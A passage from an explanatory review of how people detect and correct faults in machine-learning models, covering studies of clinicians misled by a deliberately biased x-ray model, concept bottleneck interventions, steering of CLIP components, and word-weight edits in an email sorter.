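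People repeatedly made two mistakes when reading the explanations. Some assumed that whatever the map highlighted must be a good reason if the picture was classified correctly and a bad reason if it was not. Others formed a theory from a few pictures and did not check it against more. One participant decided that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for other faults. When the researchers warned people not to assume that a correct answer had a good reason behind it, people reconsidered, which suggests that a little training in the tool could help.

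People with experience of image models generally found more faults, and some of those without it did not know where to begin. But the charts leave out three of the most experienced participants, who did not want to look for faults by examining features. One of them cared only about failures that the tool did not cover. Each level of experience had only five to seven participants, too few to estimate reliably how much experience helps. None of the participants knew much about birds, so the study can't show what an ornithologist would have added.

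### Clinicians and systematically biased models

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians' expert knowledge protects them from a biased model. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states.

Each participant saw up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't meet the body's needs. Participants read the symptoms and test results, looked at a chest x-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the first two cases came without a model's predictions, to measure ordinary accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three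 from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the x-ray that the model had used. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which predicted that pneumonia was likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common at that age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. The researchers had meant the heatmaps to be obvious, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they expected clinicians to notice the problem and stop relying on the model.

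Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | No explanation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses considerably less accurate, and the heatmaps did not reliably reduce this loss. The estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They could still have helped substantially, since a true benefit of 7 points would undo more than half of the loss. But clinicians with heatmaps still did clearly worse than they had without any model. Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

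Any of these clinicians could have explained that weak bones don't cause pneumonia, but we can't tell from their diagnostic accuracy why that knowledge didn't help. They may have overlooked the highlighted bones, thought a highlight only showed where to look, or noticed the problem and followed the prediction anyway. In the university's article, Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, which suggests she attributes much of the failure to how clinicians read the tool.

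The study took place online, and its participants were younger than average, with a median age of 34. The Hospitalist also reports that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better than those who make treatment decisions. Radiologists seem the most likely to, since they routinely read x-rays.

Some more recent work is more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw explanations. They were significantly more accurate with explanations, and the gain was almost unrelated to how much experience they reported with dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification. But an overall gain in accuracy does not show that the dermatologists could recognise a biased classifier. Explanations also looked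 helpful in the *JAMA* study as long as the model was sound.

Specialists do not always benefit measurably from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they examined, or 15.7%, to have a low risk of bias.

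*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a randomised study of 259 clinicians, tested hiding bad predictions instead of explaining them. The clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure, and inaccurate predictions made those decisions significantly worse. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The increase in missed treatment occurred only among clinicians who had not used AI before. Familiarity with AI may therefore matter separately from medical skill, although a difference between subgroups is only tentative evidence. Withholding predictions also requires a system that can identify which ones are bad.

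Of the four studies, only the *JAMA* study compared a deliberately biased model with and without explanations. It is therefore the most direct evidence, but it tested one kind of explanation in one group of clinicians.

### Why expertise does not solve the problem

Experts are useful because they can judge whether a signal is relevant, but they may not look for the signal themselves. The pneumonia doctors could judge the rule only after the researchers had noticed it and brought it to a meeting. In the bird study, people who would have rejected water as evidence for a duck species did not look for it.

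Expertise can also hide faults, because people who know a subject well can often think of a reason why an odd pattern might be real. The pneumonia doctors did this correctly, but in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant defended the model's treatment of widowed people by saying they are more likely to inherit assets. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, shows how easily this could happen in medicine. The researchers created faulty explanations for insulin doses by randomly shuffling which patient features went with which contributions. Experts then had to check the results for combinations that might occur in rare but real patients, because even a random explanation can look medically sensible.

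Time also limits what experts can check. Caruana and colleagues built another model, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, and they acknowledge that experts cannot examine so many carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, and present the top six for each of three patients. This makes the explanation manageable, but a fault that affects only a small group of patients could easily rank too low for anyone to see. Doctors on a busy ward would have even less time than researchers, and could experience the same information overload that may have affected people pricing apartments.

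Small displays can take longer to understand than people expect. A participant in the income study complained that the charts encouraged fast thinking, although "every detail about them requires that I think slow". An expert who glances at a heatmap may feel informed without having checked anything.

Some of the difficulty of reading the tool comes from its design. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that built a system for estimating patients' risk of a medical condition. The developers expected clinicians to ask for technical explanations of the model, but the clinicians wanted to compare what the model detected with their own observations, and graphs let them do this. Such a display makes better use of medical knowledge than a chart of unfamiliar scores. However, the study examined what clinicians needed to trust the system, and a display that earns trust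 may not help people find faults. Concept bottleneck models also present clinical measurements that a doctor can check, which raises the question of whether experts can use them to correct an output.

### Comparing experts with lay people

None of these studies gave the same faulty model and the same explanations to both subject experts and lay people. The *JAMA* study had only clinicians, and the income study had only people who knew machine learning. The bird study compared levels of experience with image models, but everyone relied on the same page of facts about birds. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included machine-learning researchers and people unfamiliar with the field, but its pictures were of dogs, so nobody had much of an advantage in subject knowledge. Comparing results across studies can't isolate the effect of subject expertise, because the faults, explanations and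 measures all differ. If clinicians missed the highlighted bones and students noticed the snow behind the wolves, the snow may have been easier to see.

A fair comparison of radiologists and lay people could show both groups heatmaps from two chest x-ray models, one sound and one biased, and ask what each model relies on. Diagnostic accuracy would be a poor measure, since radiologists would score higher even without an explanation. Training half of each group to read the heatmaps beforehand would separate the effect of knowing the tool from the effect of knowing medicine.

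The studies also had people work alone, whereas the pneumonia team found the fault in its model together. The researchers could read the rule but needed the doctors, who had not gone looking for it, to explain it. An experiment could test whether a doctor and an engineer working together find more faults than two doctors or two engineers, and whether they also raise more false alarms.

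## Correcting one prediction by changing concepts or internal components

Someone who notices a wrong output can sometimes correct it without repairing the model, like the radiologist who overrides a supposed bone spur. The correction applies only to that input, which is enough for a one-off error. When the model has learned a spurious correlation, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, recommend changing the whole model, for instance by permanently editing how it uses a concept.

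### A sparrow with a striped chest

Concept bottleneck models make it easy to correct a single prediction because a person can change a predicted concept before the model's second stage uses it to compute the output.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small model of this type to tell two birds apart, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Its first stage gives each of six visible features a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The second stage multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability. With three of the features and invented weights, it might look like this:

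s = 1.5 × striped chest + 1.0 × white throat − 1.2 × warm-coloured chest

probability of Savannah sparrow = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, but the first stage misses the stripes and gives them −0.6. It gives the white throat 0.5 and the warm-coloured chest 0.2. The sum is −0.9 + 0.5 − 0.24 = −0.64, which makes the probability of Savannah sparrow 35%, so the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. A person who can see the stripes clicks on "striped chest", and the interface sets its value to +1. The sum becomes 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.24 = 1.76, the probability rises to 85%, and the prediction changes to Savannah sparrow.

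A mistaken click affects the prediction just as much as a correct one. If the model had correctly given the stripes a value of 0.6 and the person had wrongly marked them as absent, the probability would have dropped from 76% to 22%. So the benefit depends on whether people can tell which concepts the model got wrong.

### Corrections from an answer key

Koh and colleagues provided the first evidence that such corrections help, using a program to replace the model's concept values with the true ones. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of arthritis grades from 0 to 3. They suggested that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

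They call the results of their test on bird photographs optimistic for two reasons. They had given every bird of a species the same features by majority vote, so a "true" value described the typical bird of that species and partly revealed the answer. Real experts also make mistakes.

Replacing predicted concepts with their true values doesn't always help. In one version of the x-ray model, training had put far more weight on the arthritis grade than on the concepts, and inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error. The value labelled "bone spur" no longer closely matched real bone spurs, and the second stage had adapted to the values it usually received, so a radiologist could correct a bone spur accurately and get a less accurate grade. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) found more generally that learned concepts may not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

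Recent papers still often report corrections that no person made. The caption edits described earlier, which *Caption Bottleneck Models* calls human intervention, raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 categories with the most errors, but each edit used the correct answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that using the dataset's concept labels corrected 60.67% of a bird classifier's errors but also changed 9.92% of its correct answers. Overall accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial tests for these models, can limit how many concepts the simulated user corrects. This is more realistic, but the simulated user still never picks the wrong concept because it has access to the correct answers.

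### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used people instead of the program in two studies, one with experts and one with lay participants.

The experts were 12 dermatology consultants and trainees. Each judged whether ten skin images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They had a second opinion from a concept bottleneck model, based on 22 clinical concepts, and could move a slider for each concept to see whether the model's output changed. One group also saw saliency maps, which highlight parts of the image. The model was right on 70% of these images.

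The doctors' diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time. Those who changed at least one concept did about as well as those who changed none (78.6% and 78.0%). Doctors with saliency maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% without, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so we don't know whether it helped the doctors.

Furby and colleagues also measured how often doctors agreed with the model, which they treat as a sign of trust. Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's 82% of the time when they left the concepts alone, but matched its original output only 66% of the time when they used the sliders to change a concept. The lower figure is close to the model's real accuracy, and the researchers conclude that using the sliders kept doctors from trusting the model too much. However, doctors may have used the sliders mainly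 on images where they already disagreed with the model. Changing concepts also did not bring the model closer to the doctors' views, since its final output still matched their diagnoses 66% of the time. The researchers also report a figure of 78%, but this counts a match with any output the model produced while the doctor was moving the sliders.

In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first game alone, then got suggested moves from a model whose concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. An accurate model chose the best move 98.9% of the time, and an inaccurate one did so 81.3% of the time because the aces and sevens in its training data had a different design. (One passage of the paper gives 99.8% and 96.4%, which are the models' accuracies at recognising the concepts.) For each model,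 four groups of 13 people saw different amounts of explanation. The table shows how often players chose the move that a strategy guide recommends.

| What players saw | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: did not use sliders | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, concepts and sliders: used sliders | 83.8% | 84.3% |
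| All of these and saliency maps: did not use sliders | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| All of these and saliency maps: used sliders | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.08, so the evidence is weak.

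Sliders seemed to help only with the inaccurate model, which makes sense because it had more concepts to correct. But only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, so each figure for slider users comes from a small, self-selected group. Across both models, slider users did not do significantly better than everyone else. The paper's table gives them a slightly lower score, 83.3% compared with 84.7%, but the two figures are probably swapped, since only the reverse order fits the overall average of 83.6%.

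When players changed a concept, their agreement with the model rose from 77% for its first suggestion to 83% for its last. Furby and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, and warn that trust can become excessive. Some players may instead have adjusted the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted.

In most conditions, people's changes made the concepts more accurate, but they rarely made the model's outputs more accurate. The researchers suggest that people and models rely on different concepts. Exploration may also have contributed, since 44 of the 55 changes made with the accurate model and no saliency maps looked like attempts to see how the model would react. Such changes can easily produce wrong outputs without misleading anyone.

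### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for having small groups and for using sliders with intermediate values for concepts that are either true or false. Their own experiments were much larger, with 363 people judging whether emails were fraudulent and 342 telling the two sparrows apart. Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model was right on eight of them. In the most interactive group, people could switch any of the six concepts on or off with a click.

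| Support | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People with any form of support did better on emails than people working alone, but on sparrows only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better. Seeing concepts also helped people avoid some of the model's errors. On emails that the model got wrong, people who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

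People randomly assigned to a version where they could change the concepts did no better than people who could only look at them, so this comparison does not support the claim in the paper's summary that the interactive component in particular can improve accuracy. The claim relies mainly on the sparrow photographs for which people chose to change a concept. They classified 88% of these correctly, compared with 79% of the photographs for which they changed nothing. After the researchers excluded the 35% of people who could change concepts but never did, the rest of that group scored 86%. This was higher than the score of people who saw only the model's answer, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

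People who use an optional feature may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That is fair, but extra care could matter more with sparrows, where people can find the answer by looking more closely at the picture, than with emails, where they may disagree about whether a message conveys "time pressure".

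The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people in the sparrow experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and these failures were concentrated in the group without support. They then assigned later recruits to whichever groups needed more people, but they report the same results for the first 400, whom they had assigned at random.

People changed 33% of the wrong concepts but only 5% of the right ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9%, respectively, for emails. They still left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. The program in the earlier tests corrected every concept the researchers told it to, which helps explain why its gains were much more consistent.

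### Turning an internal component up or down

Most neural networks have no layer of named concepts that a person can edit. A person can instead change such a network's output by steering, which means raising or lowering the activity of an internal component while the network runs. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave people a tool for steering CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions.

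CLIP represents an image as a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of components that people can interpret more easily. Each component has an activity a, and the tool describes it with words and example images, such as pictures of women. The tool also gives each component an attribution, as LIME does for words. The user then picks a component and sets a slider m between −1 and 1, which gives it a new activity:

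a′ = a(1 + m)

Say the component for "woman" has an activity of 3.3. At m = −1, the new activity is 3.3 × 0 = 0, which switches the component off. At m = 0 it stays at 3.3, and at m = 1 it doubles to 6.6. The tool then runs the rest of the model with the new value and shows the new output.

Unlike a click in the sparrow model, this slider can't add something the model has missed altogether, because a component with zero activity stays at zero at every setting. As in the sparrow model, changes apply only to the image on the screen.

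### Eight practitioners fix two faults

The study's participants were eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. In sessions of about 40 minutes, they worked on two preselected faults. In the first, words written over a picture overrode what the picture showed, and in one example the model classed a banana as a zebra. The second was a gender bias in which replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the predicted job toward a lower-status one.

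For each fault, participants first studied the components and their attributions. The researchers then switched on the sliders so participants could try to correct the output.

| | Text over the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the component responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the output | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

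The average of 1.5 comes from the paper's text and matches the entries for individual participants, although the paper's own table prints 1.3.

One participant corrected the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or finding the component. The tool displayed the correct label beside each picture, so a person could keep moving sliders until the output matched it. Someone could use the same method to deliberately move the output toward a wrong label.

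Another participant recognised that text was causing the error but didn't identify the component responsible. Instead, they strengthened components related to what the picture actually showed, such as one related to bananas. The model then classified the banana correctly, but it still responded to the text. This fix also required knowing that the picture showed a banana, which a user of an image classifier may not know.

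Most participants misunderstood the slider. Only one knew that it multiplied a component's activity, while others thought it adjusted the model's weights or trained the model further. Even that participant corrected the gender bias without identifying the component responsible.

Steering seemed to encourage participants to test their ideas. Six of the eight stated a hypothesis about the cause before changing anything, and six later based their trust on how the model had responded. But Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute this to steering alone, because everyone used the sliders after spending time with the explanations and may have become more familiar with the task. The study had no control group that continued without sliders. The gender bias always came second, so practice may also explain why participants needed fewer attempts to correct it.

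The researchers also warn that both faults were easy to see in the pictures and that the perfect success rate is weak evidence of how people would do with subtler ones. One participant asked for a problem they couldn't work out on their own.

The study also did not check whether the corrections would work on other images. Switching off a component that responds to writing might correct the banana prediction but cause errors on shop signs or book covers, where the writing matters. Three participants were concerned that fixes to individual predictions might not carry over to others, and one suggested showing a score for how a change affects the whole model.

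### Why a successful change can mislead

If changing a component removes an error, the component can affect the output, but it did not necessarily cause the error. Changes to other components might have worked equally well, as turning up the banana component did. One participant, however, said that removing the activity related to text and getting the right answer was proof of the hypothesis.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Previous researchers had tested which of the model's 1,024 attention heads, units that let it use information from earlier words, had activity that best distinguished true answers from false ones. They selected 16 heads this way and made the model more truthful by editing them. Simple edits to these heads worked much better than the same kind of edits to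 16 random heads, which seems to show that the selected heads control truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then optimized the edits at each location. After this, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as further training that was not limited to particular heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that worked equally well alone, though none of the five had been good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If edits in several unrelated places can produce the same improvement, success in one place is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

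This result doesn't apply directly to the sliders, because a trained edit can make complicated changes, whereas a slider only scales one component. Success with a slider is therefore somewhat better evidence. The experiment also covered only one behaviour in one older model. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already pointed out that a successful edit does not by itself show that changing that component was necessary or the best option.

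A person who changes an output may therefore still not understand what caused it. A better test is whether they can predict what the same change will do on other inputs. If the writing component caused the banana error, switching it off should also correct errors on other pictures with misleading words, have little effect on pictures without words, and work better than switching off other components with high attributions.

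## Correcting the model itself

Changing a concept or moving a slider corrects one output. Changing how a model treats every input requires one of the three types of update described earlier: editing the parameters, editing the training data, or changing the training process. The last suits feedback such as "ignore the background", which doesn't correspond to any single parameter or example.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that tested which technique works best for which task or type of model. The three approaches also can't be ranked from the main experiments, which differ too much in the faults they studied and the measures they used.

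### Adjusting word weights in an email sorter

The best evidence on direct edits comes from EluciDebug, the email sorter mentioned earlier. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested it with 77 people who had at most taken an introductory programming course. The sorter had to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. For each topic, it estimates how likely a word is to appear:

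Pr(word | hockey) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages about hockey. p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, that keeps the probability above zero. Users change p by dragging a bar. Suppose "goalie" has not yet occurred in any training message and the sum is 100 for both topics. The word then has a probability of 1/100 under each topic and does not affect the prediction. If a user drags the hockey bar up until p is 5, the probability under hockey becomes 5/104, or about 4.8%. Each "goalie" in a message now multiplies the odds of hockey by about 4.8.

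As the user labels more messages, F grows, and the effect of p would gradually shrink. EluciDebug therefore rescales p so that the user's edit keeps its influence, but this also means that a mistaken edit keeps affecting the model.

The sorter started with only five labelled messages on each topic. Participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible, and could label any of another 1,185 messages. One group of 40 people also saw explanations and could add, remove and reweight words. The other 37 could only label messages. Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging in that folder that the sorter put there. A perfect score is 1.

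| | Explanations and word edits | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | |
| Words removed | 8.2 | |
| Word weights adjusted | 18.3 | |
| F1 of the sorter they used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when the sorter could use every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The last row comes from an analysis after the experiment, and it reverses the result. During the experiment, the labels-only group's sorter was limited to ten automatically chosen words at a time. When the researchers let it use all the words in the labelled messages, the labels-only group produced the better sorter, but that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. For the same number of actions, the group that could edit words always did at least as well. Editing words is therefore most useful when there are few messages to label, as with a new folder.

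Kulesza and colleagues also report that the people who saw explanations understood the sorter better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test, compared with 10.4 for the others. But the explanation group had a list of important words in front of them during the test, and most of their advantage came from questions about less obvious words. Because the same group received both the explanations and the editing tools, the study can't show how much each contributed.

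The sorter's main fault was too little training data, which everyone knew how to fix. Still, participants removed an average of 7.4 of its ten initial words. A sorter trained on ten messages probably picks up many words by chance, so some of this work resembled removing spurious correlations.

### Striking out words and switching off features

The online workers who struck out words in posts about Christianity and atheism changed the training data instead. They only had to decide whether a word was relevant, not how much it should count. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the classifiers improved after each of the three rounds.

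However, striking out a word removes every use of it, including the useful ones. "Paul" might be the name of a frequent poster in one message and of the apostle in another, where it is good evidence of the topic.

A neural network may not use individual words as separate features at all. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, together with Lucia Specia, built a system called FIND in 2020 for networks that learn their own features, each of which responds to certain patterns of words. FIND shows each feature as a word cloud, and several online workers judge whether it is relevant to the task. The developer then disables the rejected features and retrains the network. In simplified form, the last stage of the network computes

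score = b + m₁w₁h₁ + m₂w₂h₂ + …

Here h is how strongly a feature responds to the text, and w is its weight. The switch m is 1 for a feature the workers kept and 0 for one they rejected. Retraining can change the weights but not the switches, so the network can use only the remaining features.

FIND worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in an abusive-language detector, than on subtler ones, such as a product-review classifier's errors on a new type of product. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this to global summaries being too coarse. A feature may also respond to both insults and words for women, and the workers cannot remove one response without removing the other.

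Striking out words and disabling features both remove something the model has learned. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that adding knowledge is harder, especially when a model is opaque, because the missing knowledge may not appear in the explanation.

### Describing a fault in plain language

People can also describe a fault in their own words. In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 26 non-experts did this for two image classifiers. One classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds and had learned to rely on the background, while the other classified people in photographs as blond or not and had learned to rely on gender.

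The system shows images from one class in two groups, those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The user then completes a sentence describing what the misclassified images contain, such as "forest". CLIP, a model that matches images to text, measures how closely each image fits the description. The system sorts the images by fit and shows how well the description separates errors from correct answers. The user can then try again. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each classifier.

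To use a description, the system divides the training images of that class into those that match it, D₁, and those that don't, D₂. It then retrains the last layer of the classifier to make this quantity small:

max( L(D₁), L(D₂) )

L is the average loss, a measure of error. Standard training can leave a large loss on a few waterbirds in forests if the classifier does well on the many waterbirds near water. Here only the larger of the two losses counts, so the classifier has to improve on whichever group it handles worse.

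The researchers judged the results mainly by worst-group accuracy. For the birds, this is the lowest accuracy among waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.

| | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Hair colour, worst group | Hair colour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Standard training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
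| Descriptions, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Descriptions, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |

For hair colour, the average participant more than doubled worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, while average accuracy fell by about two points. The benefit was much less clear for birds, where worst-group accuracy rose by 6.4 points but average accuracy fell by 11.9. That trade-off might be acceptable only if the classifier will often be used on birds in unusual places.

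The figures also overstate how well the participants did, because they use only each person's best description. Lee and colleagues identified the best description by retraining the classifier and checking its performance on the worst group, which requires knowing the groups. A developer who didn't yet know the fault could not choose descriptions this way. Many of the participants' other descriptions were less useful, including "wings" for the birds and "smiles" for hair colour.

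Lee and colleagues then used the tool themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They described 31 problems, such as a classifier that recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This is a useful demonstration on a realistic dataset, but the people giving the feedback had designed the system.

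### Removing concepts and retraining

Removing a spurious concept from a concept bottleneck model stops the last stage from using it, but often doesn't fully repair the model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, which reports the six sessions with graduate students mentioned earlier, shows why.

Each student examined two kinds of model on two tasks, one with pictures of birds and one with pictures of cats and dogs. In the cat and dog pictures, the misleading clue was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. One kind of model, PIP-Net, represents concepts as patches of training images. The other represents them as words, such as "beach". The students marked the concepts that seemed spurious. The table gives worst-group accuracy afterwards.

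| | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Image patches, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

On its own, removing the spurious concepts slightly improved the image-patch models but made both word-based models considerably worse. The word-based models used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. The researchers suggest that the word-based models had relied so heavily on the spurious concepts that too little useful evidence was left.

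Another problem with ordinary retraining is that the model can learn the same association through a different concept, because the training pictures still show most waterbirds near water. After students removed background concepts such as "beach" from the bird model, retraining gave "water" a prominent role.

CBDebug, the paper's own method, uses the students' choices to change the training data. It first scores every training image for the rejected concepts. It then gives each image a weight

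u = η / (1 − η)

where η is an estimate of how likely the image's combination of label and concept scores is to come from a copy of the data with randomly shuffled labels. Waterbirds near water are more typical of the original data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird in a forest might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, which makes it count 16 times as much. The method also blends or pastes pictures of rejected concepts into the images with low weights, so that the background becomes a less reliable clue.

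This produced the best worst-group accuracy of the four options on every task, but the results for the word-based bird model varied widely across sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Two students inspected each trained model, and their average agreement was 97.9% for the bird model with image patches but only 51.4% for the one with words. It is easy to see that a picture of bamboo is not part of a bird, but a word gives students less information to judge by.

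Students also started with a strong hint, because the instructions told them to look for spurious concepts and gave wolves and snow as an example. The researchers had deliberately included suspicious words among the concepts available to the model. The experiment therefore tests what happens once people know what kind of fault to look for.

### Gains from people and gains from programs

The largest improvement in that paper came from using GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, instead of people to label words as spurious. On the hair-colour task, which the students did not do, CBDebug with GPT-3.5's feedback raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On the word-based bird model, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% with GPT-3.5's feedback and 51.9% with the students'. This suggests that a program can supply this kind of feedback, but the 42.6-point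 gain on the hair-colour task does not show what people can do.

Older research also mixes human and simulated feedback. Of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, ten used feedback from people, four used simulated feedback, and one did not report where its feedback came from. All four simulations corrected the training data. In one, a program answered questions about which words mattered by checking a list of relevant words it had computed beforehand.

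The gains from real people's feedback are therefore those in the email sorter, the newsgroup posts, FIND, the two main tests of Clarify and the six student sessions. In each case, the researchers chose the task and provided a routine for using the feedback to improve the model. Only the email sorter let people adjust weights themselves.

### Fixing six errors and breaking nine other outputs

People can make a model worse even when they correct it in good faith. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe work by Ghai and colleagues (2021), who found that people usually comment on the few features that differ most from what they expect and ignore the rest. Lay people were especially poor at adjusting weights. They may know that a word should count for less, but not whether its weight should fall by a tenth or by half.

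Wu and colleagues (2019) described a related problem they called local decision pitfalls. A person makes changes that each seem sensible for the prediction they are looking at, but together the changes make the model less accurate.

Suppose an email sorter files messages under hockey or baseball by adding up the weights of their words. It chooses hockey if the sum is positive and baseball if it is negative. It has filed 200 messages, 170 of them correctly. Its owner opens ten of the errors, all hockey messages in the baseball folder. Six of them mention Boston, which has a weight of −0.8 because the training messages happened to discuss the city's baseball team. She thinks this weight makes no sense, since Boston also has a hockey team, and drags it up to +0.4.

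All six messages move to the hockey folder. But nine baseball messages that she hasn't opened also mention Boston, and they move too. The table shows the sums for a typical message of each kind, with "goal" at +0.5 and "pitcher" at −0.3.

| Weight of "Boston" | Hockey message with "Boston" and "goal" | Baseball message with "Boston" and "pitcher" | Messages filed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (original) | −0.3, wrong | −1.1, right | 170 of 200 |
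| +0.4 (her edit) | +0.9, right | +0.1, wrong | 167 of 200 |
| 0 (word removed) | +0.5, right | −0.3, right | 176 of 200 |

The owner sees the number of correct results rise from zero to six out of ten, while the whole sorter's accuracy falls from 85% to 83.5%. She was right that the weight was a fault, but she changed it too much. Removing the word would have fixed the same six errors without causing new ones.

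Her choice of messages also made the edit look better than it was. She checked only messages that the sorter had misfiled. An edit could only fix those or leave them wrong, so no edit could have looked harmful. To notice the damage, she also needed to check messages that the sorter had filed correctly.

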